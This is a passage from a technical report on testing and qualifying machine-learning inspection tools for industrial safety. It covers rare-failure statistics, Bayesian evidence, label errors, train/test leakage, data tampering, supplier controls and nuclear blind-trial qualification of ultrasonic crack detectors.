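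A large number of tests can hide this sort of weakness. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. The method converts these counts into degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and assigns only 0.08% to uncertainty because the sample is large. The researchers then add more uncertainty for doubts about the quality of the data, which the counts cannot reveal.

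### Rare hazards and the trouble with accuracy

Suppose a plant has 100,000 inspection records, of which 10 show a dangerous flaw. A tool finds 99% of the flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the good records. It will raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 in 100 alerts will point to a real flaw.

The tool is 99% accurate, but a program that passed every record without checking it would be 99.99% accurate, since it would be wrong only on the 10 flawed records. Accuracy is close to useless here because good records far outnumber flawed ones. This is another reason to report misses and false calls separately, along with how common the flaws are.

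Whether 1,000 false alerts are tolerable depends on the tool's role. As a filter, the tool would reduce 100,000 records to about 1,010, which a few inspectors could check properly. If each alert halted a production line, operators would soon stop believing the alerts. To make half the alerts true, the developers would have to cut the false-call rate to about 1 in 10,000. They could at least test that rate, because good records are plentiful.

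The miss rate is much harder to test, because only 10 of the 100,000 records contain flaws. If the tool finds all 10, the developers can rule out only miss rates above 26%. To show that the tool meets the requirement of one miss in 1,000, they would need 2,995 flawed records, which would take about 30 million records from ordinary operation. In practice, they have to get many of the flawed records from other sources or find a way to need fewer.

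### Adding evidence from before the tests

Assessors can reduce the number of tests they need by using what they already know. In Bayesian inference, an assessor writes down how likely each possible failure rate seems before the tests, then updates these beliefs, called the prior, with the results. However, nobody has a well-founded belief about every possible failure rate, and mathematically convenient priors can be too optimistic.

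Conservative Bayesian inference addresses that problem. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds, among the priors that fit them, the one that gives the worst result. A typical belief, from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), is 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

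Salako and Muhammad calculated how many more tests are needed when less is assumed about the failure rate beforehand. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, 4,602 demands without failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the number rose to 46,861. With one failure among the demands, the required totals were 9,229 and 52,320 respectively. If the stated prior beliefs are too vague, no number of later successes will be enough after a single failure.

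So the conservative method reduces the testing only when the assessor starts with strong beliefs. Take an assessor who is 90% confident, before any tests, that the crack detector misses no more than 1 crack in 10,000. The worst prior puts that 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean tests, the odds that the tool meets the requirement are:

odds = 9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ

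They reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, after 830 tests. If the assessor had started at 50%, it would have taken 3,270.

The reduction in testing comes entirely from a belief that the tool is ten times better than the tests are meant to show. For conventional software, assessors can support such a belief with code analysis, a careful development process and years of operation elsewhere. A learned model has no comparable code to analyse, and retraining makes its past record less relevant. Salako and Muhammad accept that, for very low failure rates, these beliefs strongly influence the result and someone has to justify them.

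### Choosing harder tests and simulating them

Testers can also seek difficult cases and then weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in real use. Wiesbrock's two testers would both have arrived at 90.7% this way. *CUBICS* (2026) applies the idea to learned components in vehicles, with a separate Bayesian estimate for each operating situation.

This is a good way to learn about hard cases, but it doesn't reduce the total number of tests by itself. Suppose that 1% of dangerous cracks are tightly closed and the rest are open. The developers test 59 tight cracks and the tool finds them all, which shows with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of tight cracks. Tight cracks then contribute at most 0.05% to the overall miss rate. That is half of the permitted 0.1%, and the developers still need about 5,900 tests on open cracks without a miss to show that open cracks contribute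 no more than the other half. (That limit also has 95% confidence, so the two together have only 90%.) The weights can also be wrong. If tight cracks are 10% of the total, they alone could contribute 0.5%.

Far fewer tests are needed if something other than testing covers the easy cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates this for ordinary programs. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion clean runs. If a mathematical proof covers all but a thousandth of the likely inputs, 3 million clean runs within that remaining thousandth are enough. Proofs about neural networks are too narrow for this, but a fixed rule could do a similar job in weld inspection. If the rule sends every weld with a strong echo to an inspector, and this catches every open crack, the model only has to find the tight ones. It could miss up to 10% of those and still meet the overall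 requirement, and 29 tests on tight cracks without a miss would be enough to show this. However, the rule would also produce many false calls from the edges of sound welds.

Simulation makes hard cases cheap, since a computer can generate millions of artificial cracks. But a clean run on them is evidence about artificial cracks. For a real crack and its simulated copy:

chance of missing the real crack ≤ chance of missing the copy + chance that the model treats the two differently

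Developers can make the middle term as small as they like, but they can only estimate the last term with real cracks. If the model gives the same answer for 299 real cracks and their simulated copies, its answers could still differ up to 1% of the time. Developers therefore can't claim a miss rate below about 1% for real cracks, however many simulated ones the model finds. Simulation is much better for finding failures than for proving their absence, because a failure in a realistic simulated case gives engineers something specific to check on real metal.

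### Sharing the burden between channels

If two separate channels examine each weld, and a crack escapes only when both miss it, each channel can apparently miss far more cracks than a single channel working alone could. Two channels that each miss 1 crack in 32 would together miss about 1 in 1,000. Engineers could show the 1-in-32 rate with about 95 clean tests of each channel, instead of the 2,995 needed to show the 1-in-1,000 rate for the pair.

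As with the leak detector, this works only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote, each failing on one input in a million. At one input a second, the system's probability of failure in an hour would be about 1 in 100 million if the failures were independent, but could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100 if they were not.

Programs developed separately do not necessarily fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is probably because some inputs are harder to handle, so different programmers get the same ones wrong.

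Networks trained on the same data are likely to have even more in common. Patel and Jung's system combines four networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training, and reports a car only if at least three agree. For distant cars in one of the two collections, 76% of the reports were counted as wrong. Some of these were real cars that nobody had labelled or boxes in slightly the wrong place, and the system accepted detections with quite low confidence scores. Even so, agreement between such similar networks is poor evidence that they are right.

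Channels that use different physics, such as ultrasound and X-rays, are more likely to fail independently, though a tight crack may be hard for both to detect. If 1% of cracks are invisible to both, the pair will miss at least that share, however well each channel did in its own 95 tests. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers have to measure coinciding failures directly. For the crack detector, that means running both channels on the same 2,995 cracks. A second channel may well make the plant safer, but it doesn't reduce the number of cracks needed to prove that unless there are solid grounds for assuming independence.

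## Checks and attacks on data: accuracy, independence and security

In all of these calculations, a miss is a weld that the records list as cracked and the tool reports as sound, so errors in the records can make the count of misses wrong. Suppose the developers collect 2,995 welds listed as cracked, but 30 of them are sound and were listed as cracked because of typing errors. A perfect tool will report those 30 as sound and fail a test that allows no misses. This is a nuisance but fairly safe, since the developers will look into the 30 apparent misses and find the typing errors.

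The opposite mistake, in which an inspector overlooks a crack, is worse because the weld enters the records as sound and never becomes part of the crack test. The measured miss rate therefore covers only cracks that someone has already found. If 2% of the plant's cracks are too tight for ultrasound to show, the tool can find all 2,995 known cracks and still miss at least 2% of the total.

### What has to be true of the data

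A test score means little unless the data behind it meet five requirements. For each requirement, the table gives a typical defect in the crack detector's data and a check that would find it.

| Requirement | Typical defect | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sensors | A worn probe returns weak echoes for a whole shift | Scan the reference block before and after each shift, and repeat every scan in between if the second check fails |
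| Correct times and units | The scanner records universal time and the repair log local time | Find an event that appears in both logs and compare the times; test every value against physical limits |
| Labels traceable to a physical truth | An inspector labels a tightly cracked weld as sound | Cut open a random sample of welds, including some with the label "sound" |
| Coverage of the operating conditions | The data contain no thick-walled weld that an operator scanned quickly | Count the separate welds in each combination of conditions |
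| Test data independent of training data | Images of one weld are in both sets | Give each weld a number and search both sets for shared numbers and near-identical images |

Errors in times and units are easy to overlook because each value can look normal alone. If the two clocks are an hour apart, a scan from just after a repair can appear to come from just before it, and the sound weld gets the label "cracked". A wall thickness of 0.5 is impossible in millimetres but ordinary in inches, so a range check would catch it, but the check would miss an inlier such as the altitude in the flight example.

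Labels are the most expensive part of the data to check. To be certain whether a weld is cracked, a laboratory has to cut it out, polish the cut face and examine it under a microscope, which destroys the weld. Most developers instead ask people to label the same images that the model will be given. A model's score against these labels measures how well it agrees with those people. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists more mundane sources of error: labellers without expertise, poor communication, mistakes in encoding the data, and experts who use different terms or spellings for the same thing.

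### Label errors in widely used test sets

Some labels in standard test sets are wrong, though researchers long treated them as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked ten of these sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). An algorithm compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not been trained on that example, and flagged likely errors. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a sample for the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

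They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. The rate was 5.8% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

A later paper on ImageNet, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), reports a much higher error rate, based on two projects in which people relabelled the 50,000 validation images. 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to one relabelling and 15.7% according to the other. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the error rate depends partly on who checks the labels and what they count as an error.

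Label errors are concentrated among a model's apparent failures. Guo found 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were hard cases, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name. Testers can therefore find many label errors quickly by checking a tool's failures. But if they check only failures, they will correct the label errors that lower the tool's score and miss those that raise it, which will inflate the score. They should also recheck a random sample of the tool's successes.

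An average error rate can also hide a category with much worse labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) finds that about 10.5% of the labels in a widely used set of scanned documents are wrong, but 31% are wrong among letters, mostly because letters are hard to tell from memos. The equivalent in weld inspection would be tight cracks, where the labels are probably least reliable and the tool most needs testing.

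For a tool that finds people near a machine, the most likely label error is a missing label. If nobody has labelled a man at the back of the picture, the test counts detecting him as a false alarm and does not penalise a model for missing him. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers relabel four sets of street scenes and everyday photographs, with at least 11 people judging each object. Expert checks found that the original labels left out 11% to 19% of the visible objects in three of the sets and 41.5% in KITTI, a set of driving scenes, though the KITTI figure includes regions that the original labellers had deliberately ignored.

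The new labels changed the scores, especially on KITTI. One detector trained on KITTI's original labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3 in average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without false calls. A general-purpose detector that had not learned KITTI's conventions rose from 29.2 to 39.4. On the other three sets, most scores moved by less than ten points and the detectors' ranking stayed much the same. Northcutt and colleagues likewise found that correcting labels did not change the ranking of models on the sets they examined. A stable ranking helps a researcher choose between models, but it doesn't help a plant show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, because that is an absolute figure.

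Software can find only some of these errors. Penquitt and colleagues tested several automatic methods on the real errors they had found. The best method, which was also one of the simplest, lists objects that a detector reports but the labels omit, ranked by the detector's confidence. It found between 44% and 62% of the errors, depending on the dataset, and between 28% and 57% of its suggestions were right. Three published methods, which earlier researchers had tested mainly on artificial errors, did worse.

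Auditors have to check a random sample of labels to estimate the error rate without such bias. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) calculates how many checks this takes, using methods that let auditors follow the estimate as they work and stop when it is precise enough. For a set of 30,908 ImageNet records with about 8% wrong labels, these methods needed roughly 1,400 to 1,540 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points.

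*Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) describes a large collection of product-defect images that software had labelled. To audit the labels, three inspection experts relabelled 6,000 images from 29 kinds of scene, and a statistical test found no significant difference in label quality between the scenes. The researchers take this as confirmation that there is no difference, but a non-significant result can't confirm that. The experts also worked from images, so their agreement with the software doesn't establish what was physically there.

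The same researchers then randomly replaced 5% of the training labels with wrong ones, and the model's average precision fell by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random errors in training data tend to cancel out. Systematic errors, such as always labelling tight cracks as sound, teach the model to repeat the mistake. Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors in their datasets were systematic. Larger models reproduced those errors more often than smaller ones, so they scored better against the wrong labels and worse against the corrected ones.

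### Leakage between training and test sets

A test set with perfect labels can still give a misleading score if it overlaps with the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, and some of the clearest evidence comes from rolling bearings, the rings of steel balls or rollers that support turning shafts. Damaged bearings vibrate in a characteristic way, and engineers train models to detect the damage from vibration recordings. But each bearing also has its own vibration pattern. If recordings of one faulty bearing are in both the training and test sets, the model can recognise that pattern and give the label it learned for that bearing, without having learned anything about faults.

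In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. Earlier studies had changed the training and test sets together, so their lower scores could have come from training on fewer bearings. Vieira and colleagues left each trained model unchanged and varied only the test recordings. Their score is the chance that the model rates a recording with a given fault as more suspicious than one without it, averaged over fault types, so random guessing would score 50%.

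| Public dataset | Tested on later parts of the training recordings | Tested on the same bearings under other loads or with worse damage | Tested on new bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Paderborn University | 100% | 92% | 61% |
| Case Western Reserve University | 100% | 100% | 64% |

These results are for one network that received the recordings as frequency spectra. The pattern was similar with two other forms of input, though with one of them the Paderborn score on new bearings was 77%. The Case Western models had only three training recordings each, so their poor results on new bearings are unsurprising, but it is striking that such a model could score 100% on the same bearings under a different load.

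The middle column, where the load has changed, is a fair test if the plant will use the model only on the bearings in the training set. Once the plant replaces those bearings, the last column is the relevant test. Even a respectable score in that column may not be good enough in practice. In a separate experiment on the Paderborn data, the best network scored about 80% on new bearings. When set to catch 90% of outer-ring faults, it also raised an alarm on 60% of the recordings without that fault.

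Leakage can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings, each with three fault-related features and one that identified the bearing. Because of noise, no method could classify new bearings with more than 90.3% accuracy. When the test set contained bearings from the training set, two simple models beat that limit, which is possible only by memorising bearings. The model that was better at memorising scored higher on that test set, but it was less accurate than the other model on new bearings when the training set contained four or more bearings.

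The mistake is very common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025, ten of them drawn at random from one engineering journal. Eight split their recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. Seventeen reported scores above 97%. The sample is small, but earlier reviews found much the same. Of 41 papers that used the Case Western data, 40 had a design open to this bias, and only 6 of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 split their data rigorously.

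In studies that report ordinary accuracy, a proper split has cut it from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60%. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) finds that the choice of split can change accuracy by more than 70 percentage points with the same data and type of model. It proposes a routine leakage audit, in which researchers report the score under both a careless split and a strict one. A large gap suggests that the model has been memorising.

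Removing one kind of leakage can leave another. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports that overlapping stretches of the same recordings were in both its training and test sets, which the headline accuracy had not revealed. After this and several other errors were corrected, accuracy was still 100% on three of the four loads in the Case Western data. But holding out a load leaves the same bearings in both sets. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) makes this point about its own results on these data, which it describes as a test of changed conditions without an independent set of bearings.

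Developers of the crack detector should put all the images of a weld on the same side of the split. If they claim that the tool works at other plants, they should hold out all the data from some plants. Industrial records often don't identify individual parts, and in that case Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out all the data from some sensor locations. Developers also have to split the data before processing it. If they first rescale all the images using the average brightness of the whole collection, or make altered copies of images before splitting them, some information about the test set reaches the model.

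### Scarce failures and artificial data

Strict splitting uses up scarce data quickly. The Ottawa set has 20 bearings, and Vieira and colleagues used 17 from Paderborn. They found that models did better when the same number of training samples came from more bearings, so longer recordings of the same few bearings did not make up for having fewer of them.

One way to stretch a small set of real failures is augmentation, in which developers alter real recordings, for example by cutting out random segments or making the signal stronger or weaker. This teaches the model to ignore differences that engineers already know are irrelevant. It also works well for defects with simple effects, such as a dead element in the ultrasonic probe, which a developer can imitate by setting that element's signal to zero. But 50 altered copies of a crack still represent only one crack, and the formula for correlated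 tests counts them as one.

The other way is to create failures, either on a computer or by damaging sound parts on purpose. This can fill gaps in coverage, such as thick walls scanned at high speed, and it comes with certain labels, because the developers know where they put the damage. The artificial damage may not resemble the real kind, however. The makers of the Paderborn set included bearings that they had damaged deliberately and others that had worn out in accelerated life tests. Models trained on the first group did poorly on the second, and for that reason Vieira and colleagues left the deliberately damaged bearings out. (Developers of weld-inspection tools also insert artificial flaws into ultrasonic recordings, a technique that belongs with the nuclear trials in the next section.)

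Artificial failures also can't show how often each kind of crack occurs in the plant, and they contain only the features that someone thought to include. If a simulator draws every crack as a clean gap, the artificial data will contain no cracks whose faces touch. Testers should report results on real and artificial failures separately, so that good results on many easy artificial cases don't hide poor results on a few real ones.

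### Tampering with data and models

An attacker can deliberately cause many of the same defects by altering the training data, the sensor values the model receives in service, or the model file.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) studied the first of these in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using records from a water-treatment testbed. Their 11 detectors learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when something differs from it. The researchers added records of attacks on the plant to the normal training data, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the original data, and then tested the detectors on clean data. They report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most attacks with few false alarms. The table shows five of the detectors.

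| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attack records missed with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for sequences | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local density (compares a record with its neighbours) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| Principal components (summarises overall patterns) | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
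| Isolation forest (separates records by random cuts) | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

Contamination of 1% cut the scores of the first three by about half or more. Scores fell most for detectors that compare each record with similar training records, presumably because a new attack now had close matches among the supposedly normal data. Scores hardly changed for detectors that summarise the data as a whole, but these had missed more attacks to begin with. A buyer who looked only at scores on uncontaminated data would have chosen one of the detectors that contamination weakened. Modest random noise in the stored readings did little harm to any of the detectors, though Ozbek and colleagues tried only one strength of noise.

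The study covers one testbed, and its authors acknowledge a leakage problem. For every detector except the sequence network, they split the records at random, so neighbouring moments could be in both the training and test data. The clean scores may therefore be too high. The test conditions may also have been too favourable to the detectors, since the test data and the data for setting alarm thresholds were free of tampering. In a real plant, both would probably come from the same archive as the training data. Attack records that had entered the archive as normal would then be labelled normal in the test too, and a detector that ignored them would be scored as correct.

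Ozbek and colleagues point out that records of abnormal operation can also be mixed in with the normal ones by accident, through a missing label, a misaligned time window or carelessly merged files. Engineers should therefore check the training data for contamination even if they think sabotage is unlikely.

Ozbek and colleagues review earlier testbed studies of false sensor values. Zizzo and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors can mislead a neural-network detector. Erba and colleagues found that realistic manipulation has to be consistent with the physics of the process, which limits what an attacker can do. This suggests a check that needs no machine learning. The change in a tank's water level should match inflow minus outflow, and if the readings disagree, at least one is wrong. Other researchers corrupted detectors that keep learning in service, which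 is one more reason to freeze a model.

A frozen model is also easier to protect. Engineers can compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that in practice changes whenever anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the version they tested. A match shows that the plant is running the model that passed the test. This check does not protect against contaminated training data, because the hashes can match even if the model was trained on bad data.

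### Controls on data and suppliers

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives official, voluntary guidance on these risks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical plant. In summary, the guidance recommends the following controls for data and suppliers.

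| Area | What the plant's owner should do |
|---|---|
| Storage and access | Know where the training data are, keep them under the organisation's control, and manage who can view or change them |
| Sensitive data | Keep them out of models that outsiders host; give priority to network diagrams, equipment lists, control logic and safety information |
| Foreign suppliers | Find out which governments can give the supplier orders, and whether staff abroad can reach the data |
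| Contracts | Require details of every AI feature, a list of software components, and the place where the supplier hosts its models |
| Use of plant data | Set out in writing whether the supplier may train on the data, and how it stores, encrypts and transmits them |
| Warnings | Require the supplier to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action |
| Independence | Ask whether the product works on site without a constant internet connection, and keep the power to switch AI features off |
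| Connections | Send data out of the OT network to the AI system, without giving that system standing access to the network |
| Testing and records | Test away from the live plant first, then log the model's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own |

Some of these controls are meant to stop plant data from reaching outsiders through a supplier. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and flow readings are out of date within minutes, but CISA warns that a model trained on them can retain them in statistical form for much longer. The retained data can then reveal how a plant operates or expose its trade secrets.

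Restricting the supplier's access also helps to protect the test. If a supplier has copied the plant's whole archive to its own servers, the plant can't be sure that the test welds were not used in training. The plant can keep a usable test set by holding some welds back from everyone else.

The guidance, which separately warns against using language models for safety decisions, advises owners to keep refining their models with new plant data. This advice fits poorly with the rest of safety engineering. Refinement may help with drift, but each update to a model used in a safety function counts as a modification under the safety lifecycle and is another chance for contaminated data to get in.

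The controls mainly govern who can access the data and the model. A plant could follow all of them and still have many wrong labels in its data, so it also needs the accuracy checks.

### The limits of a clean audit

Even if the developers of the crack detector carry out every check in this section and find nothing wrong, they can't rule out label errors, because the sample limits how precise an audit can be. An audit that estimates the error rate to within two percentage points is far too coarse for a requirement of 1 in 1,000. To show that fewer than 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, auditors would need 2,995 clean results, the same number as for cracks, and each conclusive check of a weld means cutting it open.

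The auditors' labels also contain errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can fail to correct errors and can introduce new ones. After Penquitt and colleagues improved the labels they studied, experts found that the labels still left out 4% to 12% of the visible objects.

An audit of existing records also reveals little about conditions that nobody recorded or about the plant after its next equipment change. It can show that a test score accurately measures performance on the welds in the test set, but the score may still be too low.

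Finally, an audit of the files may not reveal how the developers used the test set. Each time they try a new version of the model on it and keep the best one, they fit the model a little more closely to those particular welds. Suppose they try 20 versions that each miss 1 crack in 1,000, and so each have a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. The plant can prevent this only by keeping the answers from the developers until the model is frozen.

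## Blind trials: machine-learning tools that look for cracks in nuclear welds

The nuclear industry has tested its inspectors blind, without giving them the answers, for about 30 years. US utilities funded a testing programme through their research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and the programme's first qualifications date to 1994 (EPRI Journal, 2026). European specialists published a common method in 1995, which now includes guidance on machine learning. Nuclear inspection is therefore a good example of how a mature testing regime handles machine-learning tools.

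### Ultrasonic inspection and its shortage of analysts

An ultrasonic probe sends short pulses of high-frequency sound into metal and picks up the echoes. Engineers know how fast sound travels in steel, so the delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Software combines the echoes from successive probe positions into an image of a slice through the metal, called a B-scan. A crack produces an echo, but so do the far wall of the pipe, the edges of the weld and the coarse grains inside it, so the analyst has to work out which echoes come from cracks.

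Analysts who inspect nuclear welds spend most of their time looking at sound metal. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes inspecting a pressurised-water reactor's steel lid, which has 60 to 80 tubes passing through it. Analysts review the equivalent of four miles of data, in which a flaw might take up a quarter of an inch, or about one part in a million. At an estimated 90 minutes per tube, a full review takes 90 to 120 hours. Analysts get tired as they work in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut down.

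Qualified people are also scarce. *Findings of a Literature Survey on Machine Learning for Nondestructive Examination* (Ramuhalli, Sun and colleagues, 2021) lists an expected shortage of inspectors among the industry's reasons for wanting machine learning, along with savings of time and money. EPRI (2026) reports that the skills and training needed for certification in phased-array ultrasonics, in which a probe steers its beam electronically, are still in limited supply.

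### What engineers prepare before a trial

The European method comes from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). Its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), now in its fifth issue, sets out the general rules. Recommended Practice 13, *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), adds guidance for machine-learning tools. ENIQ wrote both for nuclear plants but considers the principles suitable for other industries, so the crack detector at the chemical plant could go through the same procedure.

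A qualification body decides whether an inspection passes. It can be a separate organisation, an independent unit of the utility or a panel set up for a single case. It judges the results of practical trials on test pieces with known flaws, along with a technical justification, a written argument based on physics, modelling, laboratory tests and past inspections. ENIQ wants the written argument because a statistical demonstration for every kind of flaw would often take too many flaws. As the table of failure-free tests showed, even a perfect result on a few dozen flaws can't rule out a miss rate of several per cent. The technical justification has to show that the inspection would have found possible flaws that weren't in the trials equally well.

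The plant operator first states the detection target: the component, the types of flaw, their positions and orientations, and the smallest size that the inspection must find. The flaws may be ones already found in similar components or ones that specialists expect from experience. If nobody can specify the flaws, ENIQ considers qualification impossible.

Engineers then list the influential parameters, which are all the factors that might affect the result, such as wall thickness or probe frequency. They set a range for each parameter that has a significant effect, and the qualification is valid only within those ranges. For a machine-learning tool, ENIQ adds the choice of algorithm and the dataset to the list. The dataset must cover the detection target and include representative examples of both flaws and harmless echoes.

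The list should also include how software prepares the images. In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023) found that preparing training and test images inconsistently had a major effect on a model's accuracy. Their preparation included cropping the images and adjusting their amplification, so a new default setting in the scanner's software could invalidate a qualification even if the model is unchanged.

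Machine learning changes the technical justification more than any other step. In a conventional inspection, engineers can reason from hard flaws to easy ones. A tilted crack sends less sound back to the probe than one that faces it, so if inspectors find the smallest and most tilted crack, they will presumably find the others. A few worst-case flaws can therefore represent the whole range. With a learned model, engineers can still use physics to predict the strength of the echo, but not whether the model will respond to it. The model might miss a strong echo with an unfamiliar shape even if it detects fainter echoes with familiar shapes.

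ENIQ therefore expects the justification for a learned tool to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning. It also suggests treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases, even if people find them easy to detect. This suggestion is sensible, but it requires the qualification body to know the training data well, and it doesn't fully restore the inference that a tool that detects hard flaws will also detect easy ones.

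For these experiments, developers need separate data for training, for monitoring the training and for the final qualification. ENIQ treats the independence of these sets as an influential parameter. Developers should also estimate how much the result depends on the choice of training data, for example by training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them.

Before qualification, the developers freeze the model, and ENIQ then treats it like any other inspection software. Developers who want the model to keep learning can train a second copy on new inspection data in parallel. Inspectors may not use the second copy's results, but it can become the next version once it passes its own qualification. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI told EPRI Journal that if a model kept changing in the field, "qualification would be impossible".

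### One blind trial instead of two

Traditional qualification has two kinds of practical trial. An open trial tests whether the equipment and written procedure can detect flaws that the inspection team already knows are in the test pieces. A blind trial tests whether inspectors can apply the procedure without that knowledge. ENIQ recommends one blind trial for machine-learning tools, because the software does so much of what the inspector used to do. The model must not have had access to the trial data, and its developers must not receive details of how it performs on them.

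The trial includes worst-case flaws and some smaller than the detection target. The tool doesn't have to find the smaller ones, but its results on them show how much margin it has. To pass, a tool typically must find every flaw at or above the target size and measure flaw size and position within set error limits.

To keep the answers secret, ENIQ tells qualification bodies to cover identification marks on the test pieces, lock away the pieces and drawings, and supervise the whole trial. No data may leave the site, and equipment with an electronic memory needs particular care. If the pieces will be used again, candidates learn only overall statistics about their results. These rules predate machine learning but suit it well, because a developer who took the recordings away could train the tool's next version on them.

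The fifth issue of the methodology, dated April 2026, makes few substantive changes. ENIQ rearranged several sections, added one on choosing the qualification body and included Recommended Practice 13 in its list of guidance. It still prefers open trials for equipment and procedures, because the team then has to explain every result in full. This older rule fits machine-learning tools poorly, since a team can't fully explain a neural network's results. That is a good reason for an exception, but the general methodology doesn't contain one.

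ENIQ still considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it doesn't describe the decision steps in full detail, which no developer can do for a learned model. The stated reason for the rule is that results could otherwise depend too much on one expert's experience. A frozen model doesn't have that problem because it gives every inspector the same answer. But the rule also allows reviewers to check the reasoning, which the qualification body can't do for a learned model.

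### Four cases of use

ENIQ distinguishes four ways of using a model, much like the four roles described earlier, and concludes that all of them require qualification.

| Use of the model | What the inspector examines | What the qualification has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| It screens the data separately, as a check on the inspector's own analysis | All the data | Whatever results could influence the inspector |
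| It alerts the inspector to suspicious areas | All the data | The model's results, since they influence the inspector |
| It selects the areas that need examination | Only the selected areas | Detection and position above all; type and size of flaw if the model reports them |
| It works alone | Nothing | Detection, position, type and size |

Experts disagree about whether a model used as a separate check needs qualification. One could argue that it doesn't, because a poor model apparently can't make the inspection worse if the inspector has already analysed everything. ENIQ replies that the two analyses may not stay separate. An inspector who knows that the model will check the same data may be influenced by its results, and the arrangement then becomes the one with alerts.

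A trial of the software alone won't measure how it influences inspectors. To measure that, the qualification body would have to give inspectors the same blind test with and without the tool and compare their results.

### Turning hits and misses into a curve

A trial's overall detection rate means little unless the sizes of the flaws are known. Engineers therefore estimate the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. In a hit/miss analysis, they record only whether the tool found each flaw, then fit a smooth POD curve that rises with flaw size.

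In an invented trial of the crack detector, the developers test 20 separate cracks at each of seven depths. A computer finds the curve that makes the observed hits and misses most probable:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.34 × (a − 2)))

Here a is the depth in millimetres. The last column of the table gives a lower bound with 95% confidence.

| Crack depth | Found, out of 20 | POD on the curve | Lower bound |
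|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 1.0 mm | 2 | 9% | 4% |
| 1.5 mm | 6 | 24% | 16% |
| 2.0 mm | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 2.5 mm | 14 | 76% | 66% |
| 3.0 mm | 18 | 91% | 83% |
| 3.5 mm | 20 | 97% | 93% |

The curve reaches 90% detection at a crack depth of 2.9 mm, but its lower bound reaches 90% only at 3.3 mm. Engineers usually quote the larger figure. If the plant had required 90% detection of 3 mm cracks with 95% confidence, this tool would fail, even though its estimated detection rate at 3 mm is 91%.

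On their own, the 18 hits at 3 mm would show only that the POD at that depth is at least 72%. Fitting a curve raises this lower bound to 83%, because it also uses the results at other depths and assumes that detection improves steadily as cracks get deeper.

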